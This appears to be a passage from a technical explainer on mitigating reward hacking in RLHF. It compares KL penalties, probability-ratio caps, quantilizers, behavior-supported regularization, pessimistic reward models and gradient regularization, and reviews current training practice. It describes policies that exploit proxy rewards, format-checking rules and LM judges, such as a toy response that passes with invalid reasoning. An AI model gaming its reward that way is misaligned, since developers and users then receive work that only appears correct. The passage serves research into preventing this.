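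*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework. In that framework, a policy optimized for such a proxy hacks the reward if its true reward is lower than the reference policy's. By this definition, the penalized policy in the example hacks the reward at β = 1 but not at β = 2.

### Capping the probability ratio

The KL penalty restricts an average, so it can let one rare response become thousands of times more common. A cap on the ratio π/π_ref prevents this. Best-of-n sampling has such a cap, since no response can become more than n times as likely. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, also has one. It ranks the reference model's responses by score and samples from the top fraction q, so no response becomes more than 1/q times as likely.

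With q = 0.1, the quantilizer samples from the top 10% of responses, measured by probability mass. C accounts for 0.1 of those 10 percentage points and B for the rest, so the policy outputs C 1% of the time. The table shows the true quality for different caps in this example.

| Cap on the ratio | Best-of-n | Quantilizer | Largest possible probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.98 | 0.2% |
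| 10 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 1,000 | −5.59 | −10 | 100% |

The guarantee requires no assumption about the reward model, so it holds even when the reward is heavy-tailed. With a cap of ten, the average harm from any type of response is at most ten times what it is under the reference model. In the heavy-tail example, responses scoring above 1,000 became ten million times as likely, which a cap of ten would prevent.

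A cap does not fix a reference model that gives too much probability to bad behavior. If the silent teacher appears in one of 22,000 conversations, a cap of ten on whole conversations allows it in up to one of 2,200. If the cap applies to each reply separately, the factors multiply across replies. A cap of ten also limits good responses, so one that the reference model gives once in 10,000 tries cannot become more common than once in 1,000.

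The restriction seems to lower performance. In Xu and colleagues' summarization test, best-of-n with an ordinary reward model won 28.4% of comparisons with human summaries at n = 16 and 34.2% at n = 128, while PPO with a KL penalty won 40.2%.

### Support, pessimism and flatness

Methods from offline reinforcement learning can account for the reward model's training data as well as distance from the reference model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each token as an action and the distribution of next tokens in the reward model's training data as the behavior policy. The reward model has a second output that predicts this distribution. During training, tokens with no support in the distribution are assigned the lowest possible return as their value. Supported tokens keep the ordinary Bellman target,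 so the method does not penalize responses on which the reward model has relevant data.

In a test with a gold model, the proxy ranked the better of two responses higher 75.91% of the time when the responses contained only supported tokens, and 58.10% of the time when they contained unsupported ones. Unsupported tokens are therefore a useful warning sign, although about a quarter of the proxy's judgments on supported responses were also wrong.

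Dai and colleagues trained three proxy reward models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on 30,000 comparisons labeled by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. With their method, the gold score kept rising during training and ended higher than with plain PPO, a KL penalty, a limit on the proxy score or an ensemble of four reward models. With most of these alternatives, the gold score peaked and then declined. Their method also avoided over-optimization at KL divergences where KL-penalized policies were getting worse.

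The method would stop C only if C contained a token that is practically absent from the comparison data at that point in a response. If C is an ordinary-looking answer with a false claim in the middle, its tokens may all have support in that data, and C keeps its score of 5. A network's output probabilities are also never exactly zero, so someone has to choose a cutoff.

Xu and colleagues make the reward model itself pessimistic. After ordinary training, they fine-tune it to minimize

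[ average score of its best-of-n choices − average score of the reference policy ] + w · prediction loss on the comparisons

The first part lowers the scores of the responses the reward model currently scores highest, much as conservative Q-learning does for actions. The second part, weighted by w, keeps the scores consistent with people's judgments. With n = 64, C appears among the samples for about 6% of such prompts and gets the highest score each time, so training lowers its score. Lowering it does not raise the prediction loss, because no comparison contains C.

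They tested the method on summarization, using 1-billion-parameter models and a larger language model as judge. The table gives the share of comparisons won against human summaries, with the policy's KL divergence in parentheses.

| Reward model | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

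With the pessimistic reward model, the KL penalty was unnecessary and even harmful. The best result was only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a penalty, but the new policy won 50.1% to 72.0% of head-to-head comparisons against six alternatives. In writing positive film reviews, it scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty.

Their theorem concerns best-of-n policies, whose divergence from the model they sample is at most ln 64, or about 4.2 nats. It does not cover this PPO policy, which reached 114 nats. The experiment shows that a pessimistic reward model can still work far outside the range where it was trained to be pessimistic, but it covered only two tasks and small models, so it does not show that this will happen in general.

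Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model unchanged and try to steer the policy toward regions where the reward model is accurate. They derive a connection between a reward model's accuracy and the flatness of the point where training settles. In a flat region, small changes to the language model's weights hardly affect the objective. Their method therefore favors small gradients. They report that gradient size and reward accuracy are correlated in practice, and that their method had a higher win rate, judged by GPT, than the methods they compared it with.

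They also found that resetting the reference to the current policy during training leads to flatter regions and more accurate rewards. This is surprising, because in the three-response example, repeated rounds of fine-tuning led mostly to C. Any benefit would have to come from the path training takes before it reaches the optimum.

### Current practice

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, as of 2026, most implementations still penalize KL distance from a reference policy when training on human preferences. It adds that other forms of regularization have often appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next.

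Developers are more divided over the penalty when a rule checks the answer, for example by comparing the final number in a math solution with the correct one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same penalized objective for both kinds of reward, but notes that the algorithms used in practice only approximate it. GRPO, a common algorithm for this training, included a KL penalty when DeepSeek introduced it in 2024. DAPO, a 2025 recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University based on GRPO, omits the penalty because its developers expect a model that learns long chains of reasoning to move far from its starting point. Mistral also dropped the penalty for its Magistral reasoning models in 2025, after its researchers found that the policy drifted even with the penalty and that keeping a copy of the reference model to calculate it was not worth the resources.

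The main reason for the penalty disappears when a reliable rule assigns the reward. Suppose a checker gives B a reward of 1 and the other two responses 0. The best penalized policy gives B 73% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.25, so the penalty only makes the model less accurate. The reward is also bounded, so it can't have heavy tails.

Checkers can have loopholes, however. Ackermann and colleagues describe policies that focus too much on an answer's format when a rule scores it, and policies that exploit a language model that judges math solutions. If the checker also gave C a reward of 1, because C reaches the right number by invalid reasoning, B and C would score equally without the penalty, and training could end with either. With any positive β, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio of 499 to 1 in favor of B. Even a very small penalty is therefore useful, as long as the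 loophole earns no more reward than a valid answer.
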